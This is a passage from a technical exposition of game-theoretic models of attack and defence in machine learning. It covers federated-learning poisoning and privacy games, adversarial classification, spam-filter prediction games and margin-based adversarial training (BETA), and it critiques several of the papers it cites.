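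In a larger table, the same multiple must work for every pair of attacks combined with every pair of defences. *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) gives an algorithm that checks this in time proportional to the number of entries. On a desktop computer, the algorithm found the equivalent zero-sum game for tables with 10,000 actions per player in an average of 3.6 seconds. One example in the paper is a modified version of rock-paper-scissors in which the two payoffs add up to between 0 and 19, depending on the outcome. With a multiple of 2, it is equivalent to the ordinary game, so each player should choose each action a third of the time.

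A game that passes this test also shares some useful properties of zero-sum games. Heyman and Gupta point out that the players need not agree on which equilibrium to play. Fictitious play, a simple learning process in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, also converges to an equilibrium.

### Where the idea comes from

Moulin and Vial introduced the class of strategically zero-sum games in *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978). They studied whether players can improve on an equilibrium by correlating their choices, for example by following a mediator's advice. If the two drivers each toss a coin to choose a side, they are in equilibrium but collide half the time, and both would do better with a shared signal to keep left. Moulin and Vial proved that strategically zero-sum games are exactly those in which correlation can never improve on an equilibrium that uses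 every action with positive probability.

The defender in the cost game would be better off if neither player acted than it is at the equilibrium, and the attacker's payoff would be 0 in both cases. But a mediator could not bring this about, because the attacker would attack if it knew that the defender had been told not to defend.

An older and narrower class consists of strictly competitive games, in which any change of strategies that benefits one player harms the other. Robert Aumann claimed that these are zero-sum games with the payoffs measured on a different scale, and textbooks repeated the claim without proof. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) gave two proofs. One rescales each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, counting the second player's payoffs as losses, and shows that the two tables must then be identical. If they were not,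 one could take the entry where they differ most and mix the best and worst outcomes to match the first player's payoff there. Strict competition would require the second player's payoff to match too, so the average difference between the tables over the mixture would equal the largest difference. But the tables agree at the best and worst outcomes, so the average must be smaller, which is a contradiction. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves a more general version.

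The cost game is not strictly competitive, because both players prefer the outcome in which neither acts (payoffs of 0 and 0) to the one in which both act (−0.3 and −0.2). It does belong to Moulin and Vial's wider class, and zero-sum methods can still find its equilibrium even though both players can lose.

### Choosing which clients to admit

*Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023) describes an earlier game for wireless networks, in which the server defends by choosing how many clients to admit to training. The clients are radio sensors that train a shared model to tell apart two ways of encoding data in a signal. Each sensor contributes 1,000 examples, and training lasts 100 rounds. The attacker poisons m of the n clients by changing the labels on their data, at a cost of c_A per client. The server admits i clients at a cost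 of c_D each for communication and computing.

Here c_D is the price of admitting a client, which differs from its role in the vehicular game. The server therefore saves money when it defends itself by rejecting clients, but the model becomes less accurate because it learns from fewer honest clients.

The server does not know which clients are poisoned. If there are four clients, two of them poisoned, and the server admits two, the chance that both are honest is 1/6, the chance that one is poisoned is 4/6 and the chance that both are poisoned is 1/6. In general, with U(k, i) for the model's accuracy when k of the i admitted clients are poisoned, the expected accuracy is

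$$\bar U(i,m)=\sum_{k}\frac{\binom{i}{k}\binom{n-i}{m-k}}{\binom{n}{m}}\,U(k,i)$$

The sum runs over the possible values of k. The server's payoff is the expected accuracy minus i × c_D, and the attacker's is the negative of the expected accuracy, minus m × c_A. The accuracy terms cancel when the payoffs are added, leaving −m × c_A − i × c_D. The game therefore passes the test with γ = 1 whatever the values of U, which come from training experiments and follow no simple formula.

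Sagduyu and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which both players choose fixed numbers of clients, but one need not exist. For example, the server may want to admit many clients only when few are poisoned, while the attacker may find poisoning worthwhile only when the server admits many. Because the game passes the test, a linear program will still find an equilibrium in mixed strategies when there is none in fixed numbers.

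In their results, the server's payoff per client falls as the number of clients grows, and the attacker's payoff rises. When they raise the costs of attack and admission, the attacker's payoff falls and the server's eventually rises. They explain that the attacker's lower payoff helps compensate the server for its own higher costs. This explanation works only if the attacker responds by poisoning fewer clients, because the server gains nothing when the attacker pays more for the same attack.

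In another version of the paper's game, two clients each decide for themselves whether to take part. A client that stays out still receives the global model but avoids the cost, so each would prefer the other to do the training. As the costs rise, the clients take part less often, attacks become more frequent, and the attacker's payoff does not fall.

This version has three players, and the test above is for two-player games. The structure is similar, because the attacker's payoff plus half of each client's payoff again adds up to costs that each depend on only one player's action. But this helps less here, because games with more than two players may keep only weakened forms of the useful zero-sum properties (*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, 2016). For instance, the two clients may both lose because each leaves the work to the other, a problem that a game between one attacker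 and one defender can't represent.

### False alarms and detection

The FedBBA defence used the harshest penalty available because its model had no cost for false alarms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) shows that adding such a cost need not make a game harder to solve. Its model is not specific to federated learning, but a server deciding whether an unusual update is malicious faces a similar problem.

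The defender observes how a user behaves and decides whether to flag the user as an attacker. A fraction p of users are attackers. Each attacker chooses a behaviour v that earns it a reward R(v), and pays a cost c_d if the defender flags it. The other users behave at random and don't play strategically. If F is the share of these normal users whom the defender's rule would flag, and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm, the payoffs are

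$$A=R(v)-c_d\,[v\text{ flagged}],\qquad D=-A-\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,F$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the rule flags v and 0 if it does not. The payoffs add up to the false-alarm term, which depends only on the defender's rule, so the game passes the test. The defender's payoff is also exactly the negative of the attacker's payoff in the equivalent zero-sum game. Its equilibrium strategy therefore keeps the full guarantee, and its payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The attacker's payoff may differ from one equilibrium to another.

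Dritsoula and colleagues use this equivalence to describe the equilibrium in detail. The number of possible rules is enormous, since each behaviour can be flagged or not, and 20 behaviours already allow more than a million rules. But the defender needs only rules that flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is above some threshold, and for 20 behaviours there are at most 21 of these. It chooses the threshold at random, usually from a range that extends up to the highest reward. Within the range where detection is possible but uncertain, the attacker imitates normal users and chooses each behaviour with probability

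$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P(v)$$

where P(v) is the behaviour's frequency among normal users. This is the same logic as c_D/Δ in the two-by-two cost game. The numerator is the expected cost of flagging the behaviour and the denominator is the benefit of catching an attacker, so attacks are most frequent where false alarms are most expensive.

In one numerical example, a fifth of users are attackers, detection costs an attacker 120 and a false alarm costs the defender 140. The attacker then uses each behaviour in this range about 4.7 times as often as a normal user. Raising the cost of a false alarm makes the defender use higher thresholds, which increases the attacker's payoff and reduces the defender's.

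The model assumes that the attacker loses as much from detection as the defender gains. Dritsoula and colleagues give the example of a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it. The developer then loses future advertising income, and the store can give the space to a legitimate app. The two amounts don't have to be equal for the test, since a different γ can make up for a constant ratio between them. The model also assumes that the attacker keeps its reward when caught, so it doesn't cover a spam filter that blocks an email before anyone reads it.

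In federated learning, detection often has both effects, because a server that catches a malicious client can discard its update and ban it from future rounds. Suppose that in the two-by-two cost game, the ban lowers the attacker's payoff from attacking a defended system by an extra 0.3. Defence then reduces the attacker's gain from attacking by 0.9 instead of 0.6, while the defender's incentive still changes by 0.6. The game still passes, with γ = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

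The attacker may also have a milder attack that leads to the same ban, but whose success rate falls only from 0.3 to 0.1 under the defence. For the choice between this attack and no attack, the multiple γ would have to be (0.2 + 0.3)/0.2 = 2.5. No single value of γ works for both attacks, so the game fails the test. The ban harms the attacker without a proportionate gain for the defender, and unlike the cost of launching an attack, it depends on what both players do.

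A game that is close to zero-sum need not be much harder to solve than one that is exactly zero-sum. *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games* (2025) presents an algorithm that solves such games through a sequence of zero-sum problems, provided they satisfy a technical condition called monotonicity.

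## Private data, model quality and a server that spies

When the server tries to read its clients' data, the clients are the defenders. A client can protect its data by distorting its update before sending it, for instance by adding random noise. But the distortion also makes the global model worse for every client. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2023) modeled this conflict as the "federated learning privacy game" in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*.

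### What each side wants

The server in this game is semi-honest. To reconstruct a client's data, it starts from a guess, computes the update that the guessed data would have produced, and adjusts the guess until the computed update resembles the one it received. Its strategy is T, the number of rounds it spends on this search. Client k's strategy is d_k, the distance between its true update and the one it sends, on a scale from 0 to 1. The client's payoff is

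$$U_k=\alpha_k\,Q(d_1,\dots,d_K)-\beta_k\,V(d_k,T)-\kappa_k\,C(d_k)$$

Q is the quality of the global model, which depends on the distortion of all K clients. V is the leakage of the client's own data, and C is the cost of protecting it, such as the computing time for encryption. The three weights add up to 1 and express how much the client cares about each item. The server's payoff is

$$U_S=a\sum_{k=1}^{K}V(d_k,T)-b\,K\,E(T)$$

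where E is the cost of the search for each client, and the weights a and b also add up to 1.

Leakage is 0 if the server does not attack. Otherwise it is 1 minus the average distance between the server's guesses and the real data, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. If four successive guesses are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 away, the average is 0.4 and the leakage is 0.6. Averaging understates what the server knows by the end, because its last guess is only 0.2 away.

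Zhang and colleagues set the cost of a search lasting T rounds at E(T) = 1 − 1/T^y. With y = 1, the cost is 0 for one round, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten, and it always stays below 1. Real computing costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the zero cost of the first round causes trouble later. The server's payoff has no term for model quality, although a server that trains a model presumably wants a good one. Adding that term would not change the server's best response, because reading updates does not affect the model.

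Wu, Peng and Niu (2020), in *A Privacy-Preserving Game Model for Local Differential Privacy by Using Information-Theoretic Approach*, had earlier modelled data owners who randomise their data before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues and the survey *Ten Challenging Problems in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) both describe this as a game in which leakage is the only payoff, and the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. If only leakage counts and the modeller sets no limit on distortion, a client does best by sending pure noise, even though the model would then be useless.

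### One client and one server

In the privacy game, a client that distorts its update gives up some model quality, and a server that tries to reconstruct the client's data uses up computing resources. If both act, each loses something that the other does not gain.

With a single client, the game is nevertheless strategically zero-sum. Multiply the client's payoff by γ = a/β and add the server's. The two leakage terms cancel, which leaves

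$$U_S+\gamma U_1=-b\,E(T)+\gamma\,\bigl(\alpha\,Q(d)-\kappa\,C(d)\bigr)$$

The first term depends only on the server's choice and the second only on the client's. For example, if the server weights leakage at 0.9 and the client weights it at 0.5, the multiple is 1.8. The cancellation works because both payoffs contain the same measure of leakage.

If each player has only two options, this is the two-by-two cost game. With the numbers from the earlier example (leakage of 0.8 without protection and 0.2 with it; costs of 0.4 for spying and 0.1 for protection), the client protects its data two thirds of the time and the server spies one sixth of the time.

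### Many clients

Suppose that four hospitals train a model together and that the server always spies. If all four distort their updates, the model's quality falls by 0.4 for everyone, so each hospital's distortion accounts for 0.1 of the fall. Distortion also reduces a hospital's own leakage by 0.2. (The figures are invented, already weighted, and leave out the cost of protection.)

Each hospital gains 0.2 in privacy from distorting and loses 0.1 in quality, so it distorts no matter what the others do. When all four distort, each gains 0.2 in privacy but loses 0.4 in quality. The server also loses, because it learns less about every hospital. All five players would be better off if nobody distorted. A hospital training alone with the server would bear the entire loss of 0.4 itself, so it would not distort.

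When a hospital protects its data, the other hospitals bear most of the resulting loss in model quality. In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the weight each client gives to quality is likewise divided by the number of clients, so protection becomes more attractive as the federation grows. They assume that distortions add up. If clients add independent random noise, part of it cancels in the average, so the harm is smaller, though the clients still share it. With four equally noisy clients, the error in the average is about half the error in a single update.

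Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), in *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, try to correct this incentive with tokens. Their server does not spy and only tries to get clients to add less noise. Clients earn more tokens when they add less noise, and they need tokens to receive the new global model. Tokens expire after a fixed number of rounds, and clients may not train on a model older than that, so they cannot rely on tokens they earned long ago. Pagoti and colleagues argue that the server can get a client to keep reducing its noise until the loss of privacy outweighs the value of a newer model, without knowing either amount.

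The scheme relies on clients to report their noise honestly. Pagoti and colleagues consider lying unlikely because it would reduce the accuracy of a model that the clients want. But their analysis assumes that one client's noise level does not affect the model's value. Under that assumption, a single client can collect tokens for a false report without making the model less valuable.

Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent Privacy Game in Federated Learning*, study a game among the clients alone and let their number go to infinity. Each client then responds only to the population's average choice, which makes an equilibrium computable for large federations. In this limit, a client bears none of the harm it causes. In experiments at realistic sizes, the method reached 9.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%, and a standard method with the same noise for every client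 reached 12.0%. There was effectively no privacy guarantee at that point, because the allowed failure probability was 1.0.

### Bounds from an oracle

A client cannot see how much of its data the server has reconstructed, and the server cannot check its guesses against the real data. So the players in Zhang and colleagues' game do not know even their own payoffs. An oracle supplies a lower and an upper bound on each payoff. The oracle stands for any source of estimates, such as a mathematical analysis or an industry standard for assessing protection methods.

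Zhang and colleagues derive such bounds for updates computed from a single record. If a client distorts its update, the data that best match the distorted update are not the client's real data but a decoy. The server's error is at most the distance from its guess to the decoy plus the distance from the decoy to the real data. More rounds of search shrink the first distance, and more distortion increases the second. This gives

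$$V(d,T)\;\ge\;1-c\,d-c\,r\,T^{\,p-1}$$

The constant c limits how far apart two records can be when their updates differ by one unit, and r measures the error of the search. The exponent p lies between 0 and 1 and is 1/2 for two common search algorithms, Adam and AdaGrad. The assumption behind c implies that different records never produce the same update, which favours the server. Zhang and colleagues also assume that c + cr is at most 1, so that the bound never falls below zero.

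The upper bound on leakage is 1 when the two distances are of similar size, because they might cancel and place the guess exactly on the real data. The bound is lower when there is more or less distortion than the amount that makes the distances similar. The lower bound on model quality is the quality without distortion minus the clients' average distortion.

In a robust equilibrium, no player can raise the payoff it estimates from the bounds by changing only its own strategy. Zhang and colleagues mostly use the worst case, in which the client assumes the highest possible leakage and the server the lowest, so the leakage terms no longer cancel. In one example, c = 0.6, r = 0.5, p = 1/2, the search lasts 100 rounds, and the other constants in the upper bound are also 0.6 and 0.5. Distorting by 0.05 then lowers the server's estimate of leakage from 0.97 to 0.94 but raises the client's from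 0.9925 to 1. Distortion makes spying less attractive to the server, and spying makes distortion less attractive to the client. Because both changes have the same sign, the worst-case game fails the test that the game with true payoffs passes.

The same quirk weakens the proof that a robust equilibrium exists. The proof requires continuous payoffs, or at least players who can follow or ignore an oracle's random advice, but the client's worst-case payoff jumps at the edges of the region where the upper bound is 1.

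### When the server does not attack

Zhang and colleagues set out to find when an attacker has no incentive to attack. One of their lemmas gives an amount of distortion above which, they say, any attack has a negative payoff. But this much distortion is not an equilibrium because, as in the two-by-two cost game, a defender that faces no attack drops its protection. Any equilibrium without an attack must therefore also have no protection.

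Their Theorem 4.2 follows this reasoning. It assumes that y > 1 − p and that acr(1 − p)(2 − p) ≥ by(y + 1), and defines the server's best effort as

$$\hat T=\left(\frac{b\,y}{a\,c\,r\,(1-p)}\right)^{\frac{1}{p+y-1}}$$

According to the theorem, an equilibrium without an attack exists if and only if

$$a\,(1-c\,r\,\hat T^{\,p-1})-b\,(1-\hat T^{-y})<0$$

The left side is the server's worst-case payoff for each client when no client uses any protection. The condition therefore does not depend on how much protection clients actually use, and the server leaves the data alone only if spying on unprotected clients would not be worthwhile.

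Distortion does not appear in the formula for the server's best effort either. The lower bound on leakage subtracts the effect of distortion separately from the effect of the search, so distortion lowers the payoff from every positive number of rounds by the same amount. Protection can therefore affect whether the server spies, but not how long it searches. The later paper *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures an attack by the smallest number of rounds that brings the average error below a chosen threshold. Its bounds on this number depend on the distortion, which is closer to what one would expect.

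The formula for the best effort is also wrong. Under the theorem's assumptions, it always gives less than one round, where the payoff is at a minimum, not a maximum. Each round after the first increases the server's payoff, so the server does best with as many rounds as the model allows.

The mistake can reverse the prediction. The values p = 1/2, y = 1, c = 0.6, r = 0.5, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 satisfy all the assumptions. With them, the supposed best effort is about 0.0045 rounds and the left side of the condition is about −1.23, so the theorem predicts no attack. But an attacker who runs one round against an unprotected client loses nothing and gains 0.99 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.693. With ten thousand rounds, the attacker gains about 0.977.

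Under the stated cost formula and bounds, attacking an unprotected client for a single round always has a positive payoff, so an equilibrium without an attack cannot exist. A fixed cost of starting an attack, such as the risk of losing the clients' trust, would make such an equilibrium possible, but in the numerical example that cost would have to exceed 0.977 per client. The economic argument still holds after this correction, since an equilibrium without an attack still requires that attacking unprotected clients not be worthwhile.

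Zhang and colleagues illustrate their result with an example in which clients add noise and a server can search for up to 10,000 rounds. They set p = 1/2 and y = 1, let distortion range from 0 to 1, and set the loss from protection equal to the square of the distortion. They do not state the preference weights. In one plot, any attack gives the server a negative payoff when distortion is large. They count this as an equilibrium without an attack, but by the argument in their own proof it isn't one, because the clients would stop adding noise. In a second plot, any attack gives the server a negative payoff at every level of distortion, which would be an equilibrium without an attack. But this plot conflicts with their formulas, in which the first round takes nothing from the server's payoff and the lower bound on leakage is never negative.

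### Private recommendations

The oracle also advises the players. It draws a pair of actions at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only its own action. If neither player can gain by ignoring the advice, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Such advice helps the two drivers on a narrow road, but it cannot prevent an attack on protected data when there is one client and one server.

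If the oracle never recommends spying, a client advised to protect its data knows that the server has been told not to spy. Protection would then only lower the client's payoff, so the client ignores the advice. The oracle can therefore only recommend no protection. The server knows this too, so it obeys only if spying on an unprotected client would not raise its payoff, which is the original condition.

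Occasional recommendations to spy do not help either. In the two-by-two example, let N be the probability that the oracle recommends no action to either player, S that it recommends only spying, P only protection, and B both. The players follow the advice if

- 0.1N ≥ 0.5S, for a client told not to protect its data
- 0.5B ≥ 0.1P, for a client told to protect it
- 0.2P ≥ 0.4N, for a server told not to spy
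- 0.4S ≥ 0.2B, for a server told to spy

Together these give P ≥ 2N ≥ 10S ≥ 5B ≥ P, so all the inequalities are equalities. The only solution is N = 5/18, S = 1/18, P = 10/18 and B = 2/18. These probabilities result when the client protects two thirds of the time and the server independently spies one sixth of the time, so the oracle adds nothing to the Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues write the conditions as strict inequalities, which have no solution here. Their payoff formula makes protection without an attack a loss in every case, which restricts the payoff differences. They nevertheless treat these differences as free to take any value, and so regard the conditions for advising against every attack as easy to satisfy.

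Advice cannot help the four hospitals either, since distortion is each one's best action whatever it learns about the others.

A public commitment would help the client more than private advice. If the single client committed to protecting its data slightly more than two thirds of the time, and made the random draw only afterwards, spying would have a negative expected payoff and the server would stop. The client would then lose about 0.067 on average, half of what it loses in the equilibrium without commitment. This works only if the server can verify the commitment and the client keeps protecting its data at that rate, despite the loss, after the attacks stop.

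## Attackers and defenders who measure success differently

In the privacy game with one client, both payoffs contain the same measure of leakage, so the leakage terms cancel when the payoffs are added. They no longer cancel if the players measure success differently. Players may do so because they want different things. A spammer, for example, wants people to read its messages, which is not the same as wanting the spam filter to fail. But even players with exactly opposed interests may need different objectives if neither can compute with its true payoff, because a substitute that works for the defender can mislead the attacker.

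### Spam filters and senders

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, modelled email as a game between a filter and everyone who sends email, whom they treat as a single player. The filter wants to block spam and deliver legitimate messages. The senders want all their messages delivered. If each player loses 1 when it doesn't get what it wants, the payoffs for a single message are as follows, with the filter's first:

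| | Delivered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Spam** | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Legitimate message** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

The players have opposing interests over spam, but they all want legitimate messages delivered. In a zero-sum model that counted all of the filter's losses as the senders' gains, the senders would try to get their own legitimate messages blocked.

In the full game, the filter chooses a list of weights w, one for each feature of an email, such as a word. It adds up the weights of the features in a message and blocks the message if the total is positive. The senders change the features of message i from x_i to ẋ_i. A blocked-or-delivered payoff jumps from one value to another, which makes it hard to optimise, so Brückner and colleagues replace it with the smooth logistic loss, ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)). Here z is the filter's total and y is +1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message.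 The two players minimise

$$\text{filter:}\quad \sum_i c_i\,\ell(w^\top\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_F}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{senders:}\quad \sum_i d_i\,\ell(w^\top\dot x_i,\,-1)+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2$$

The senders' loss has −1 in place of the label because they lose from any blocked message, whatever it contains. The numbers c_i and d_i measure how much message i matters to each player, so losing a business email can count as worse for the filter than delivering an advertisement. The last term in each line penalizes the filter for using extreme weights and the senders for changing their messages so much that the messages no longer serve their purpose.

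This game fails the test for strategically zero-sum games because the filter and the senders have the same loss function on legitimate messages, so no positive multiple of one loss can cancel the other. The convenient properties of zero-sum games are therefore not guaranteed. In particular, the game may have several equilibria, and if the filter prepares for one while the senders play another, both can do arbitrarily badly.

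### When there is only one equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium under two main conditions, along with some technical ones.

The players' losses must have the same curvature. The logistic loss satisfies this condition because ℓ(z, +1) and ℓ(z, −1) differ by z, which is linear and so has no curvature. The importance weights c_i and d_i can still differ between the players.

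The penalties must also be strong enough to keep the players from driving each other to a second equilibrium. If every message matters equally, the condition for the logistic loss is ρ_F × ρ_S ≥ 1. Each penalty holds its player near a default, which is zero weights for the filter and unchanged messages for the senders, so strong penalties make each player react only mildly to the other. The filter needs a stronger penalty when the senders' penalty is weaker. With ρ_S = 8, ρ_F must be at least 0.125.

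*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) had earlier claimed a similar theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The proof relied on the claim that if the eigenvalues of two matrices all have positive real parts, then so do the eigenvalues of their sum, which is false in general.

The new condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary in practice. In tests on 400 emails at a time, two algorithms started from random points and reached the same equilibrium even when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value. With much weaker penalties, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

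### Tests on real email

Brückner and colleagues tested the equilibrium filters on four collections of email, the largest with about 170,000 messages from an email provider. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

One experiment used simulated senders. On the provider's email, an ordinary logistic filter scored 0.957 when the senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they made their equilibrium changes. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925 in the same two cases, so it was 0.033 worse than the logistic filter against passive senders and 0.013 better against strategic ones. It is therefore the better choice on average only if the senders are strategic more than about 72% of the time. On email from public mailing lists, it was 0.003 worse and 0.018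 better, which lowers the threshold to 14%.

A second experiment used the changes that real senders made over time. Brückner and colleagues trained each filter on old messages and tested it on 20 later batches from each collection, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The minimax filter in the comparison, Invar-SVM, expects spammers to delete the 25 or fewer words whose removal harms it most. It is a version of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes by as wide a gap as possible. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins and losses:

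| | Against ordinary SVM | Against Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium SVM** | 65 wins, 2 losses | 57 wins, 3 losses |
| **Equilibrium logistic filter** | 57 wins, 8 losses | 57 wins, 5 losses |
| **Invar-SVM** | 20 wins, 30 losses | |

The minimax filter, Invar-SVM, did worse than the ordinary SVM, which ignores the senders' strategy. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the payoffs, because Invar-SVM also assumes that spammers can only delete words, while the equilibrium model lets them add words too. In the logistic version of the equilibrium model, senders added about 22 words to each spam message in the provider's email and removed 31. A minimax filter that allowed for added words would have been a fairer comparison.

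The experiments also gave every message the same importance to both players, although the model allows importance to differ, so they did not test filters and senders with different priorities. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate the senders' penalty from recent email, because changing it hardly affected the results on the messages they had set aside for tuning, so they fixed it at a value that generally worked well. Training an equilibrium filter took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary one, and its advantage shrank as the number of training messages grew.

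### What a backdoor attacker wants

A client that plants a backdoor in federated learning shares part of the server's aim, much as the senders share part of the filter's. It wants its pattern to trigger the backdoor, but it also wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

An attacker can often plant a working backdoor while keeping the model accurate. In the FedGame experiments, a backdoor that nearly always worked under plain averaging barely lowered accuracy. A server that monitors only accuracy would probably miss such an attack.

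A zero-sum model can predict the wrong attack if it counts lost accuracy as a gain for a backdoor attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack succeeds 90% of the time and leaves accuracy unchanged, while another succeeds 85% of the time and lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. If a point of attack success and a point of lost accuracy are equally bad for the server, it loses 90 points from the first attack and 95 from the second. The zero-sum model therefore predicts the second attack, but a backdoor attacker would choose the first because it wants both a higher success rate and unchanged accuracy.

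Let B be the backdoor's success rate and Q the accuracy on ordinary inputs. One simple way to write the payoffs is

$$A=B+\mu Q,\qquad D=Q-\beta B$$

where μ is the value of accuracy to the attacker and β is the harm that the backdoor does to the server. Dividing the server's payoff by β and adding the attacker's leaves (μ + 1/β)Q. Both players want Q to be high, yet the game can still be strategically zero-sum. Suppose that screening the updates lowers accuracy by 2 points, poisoning lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 3. Each player's effect on accuracy is then a fixed cost of its own action, as in the two-by-two cost game, and the game passes the test.

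Screening may also remove the poisoned updates and undo their damage, so accuracy falls by 2 points whether or not the attacker poisons anything. The players' effects on accuracy are then no longer additive, and the multiple 1/β no longer works. In a table with many attacks and defences, another multiple would work only if the interaction between the players' effects on accuracy happened to be proportional to their interaction in the backdoor's success. So the shared interest in accuracy changes the structure of the game only when a defence's effect on accuracy depends on the attack.

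The server rarely knows μ, which is negative for a saboteur who wants to ruin the model and may be large and positive for a participant who also uses the model. This uncertainty is one reason some defences use reinforcement learning to prepare for several types of attacker.

### When opposed players need different objectives

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, studied a conflict that is itself zero-sum. An attacker alters an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and wins if the classifier then gets it wrong. The attacker alters inputs to a model that a single party has trained, rather than interfering with training as a poisoning client does, so the results do not directly concern federated learning.

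The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such altered images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Ideally, the attacker would maximise the number of errors and the defender would minimise it. But a tiny change to the image or the model usually leaves that number unchanged, so there is no slope for a training algorithm to follow. Both players therefore normally use a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The defender minimises this loss and the attacker maximises it.

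The substitute works for the defender because reducing the average loss lowers the limit on how many images can be misclassified. Whenever the classifier is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.069 therefore means that at most 10% of the images are misclassified.

For the attacker there is no such guarantee, because a high loss does not imply an error. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with an example whose numbers, for ten classes, could be:

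| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image A** | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Right |
| **Image B** | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses image A, which makes the classifier unsure but not wrong, so the attack fails. Image B would have succeeded. The defender then trains on images that are not the most dangerous ones.

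Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. Let f(x)_j be the classifier's score for class j, y the correct class, and η a change to the image no larger than ε. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\bigl(f(x+\eta)_j-f(x+\eta)_y\bigr)$$

The altered image fools the classifier if the maximum margin is positive, but no permitted change can fool it if the maximum is negative. The margin has a slope the attacker can use to maximise it, and finding its exact maximum is equivalent to maximising the error. In the example, the margin is negative for image A and positive for image B, so the attacker chooses B.

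A second example in the paper shows the two objectives leading to different changes. A classifier receives two numbers and scores three classes as −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), which belongs to the first class, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy moves it straight up to (0, −0.2). This lowers the correct class's score from 1 to 0.2, but the other two scores stay at 0, so the classifier is still right. Maximising the margin moves the input diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43). The correct class now scores 0.43 and the third class 0.57, so the attack succeeds. Maximising cross-entropy selects the first move because it leaves the correct class with a lower probability, about 38% compared with 40% after the second.

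The defender still minimises cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues call the result a non-zero-sum game because the players now optimise different functions, although one player's gain is still the other's loss when measured in errors. This game is non-zero-sum because of what an algorithm can optimise, whereas the spam game is non-zero-sum because of what senders want.

### BETA and its results

The algorithm, called BETA for "best targeted attack", handles each wrong class separately, so with ten classes it runs nine searches for every image. Each search changes the image step by step to raise the score of one wrong class relative to the correct one, and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the limit. BETA then keeps the altered image with the largest margin. A defender using BETA for adversarial training updates the classifier on these images. But the guarantee applies to the exact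 maximum, which a step-by-step search on a neural network may miss.

Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on the CIFAR10 photographs and attacked them with several methods. They were particularly interested in robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) examined in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In robust overfitting, continued adversarial training makes a classifier more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. The table compares accuracy at the best point during training and at the end. PGD is the standard method based on cross-entropy, MART is a refinement, and the attack in the last two columns is APGD, an automated version of PGD.

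| Training method | Unaltered images (best point) | Under attack (best point) | Under attack (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With BETA, robustness hardly declined by the end of training. The contrast was larger under a 10-step PGD attack, where robustness fell 6.8 points for the classifier trained with PGD and 0.3 points for the one trained with 10-step BETA. But all the methods were about equally robust at their best point, which a developer can reach by testing on separate images and stopping early. BETA also needs considerably more computing time than PGD in training, so its practical advantage there is modest.

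When BETA was used only to test finished classifiers, its estimates of accuracy under attack on nine highly ranked robust models were within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast. One of AutoAttack's four attacks also targets particular wrong classes, and with the same number of steps it did as well as BETA or slightly better on every model. This supports attacking wrong classes one by one, but it also suggests that existing attacks had already captured most of the benefit.

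Robey and colleagues attribute the absence of robust overfitting to the corrected objective. The experiments are consistent with this, but other explanations of robust overfitting keep the minimax game. One is that lowering the learning rate late in training makes the defender better at memorising, which upsets the balance with the attacker.

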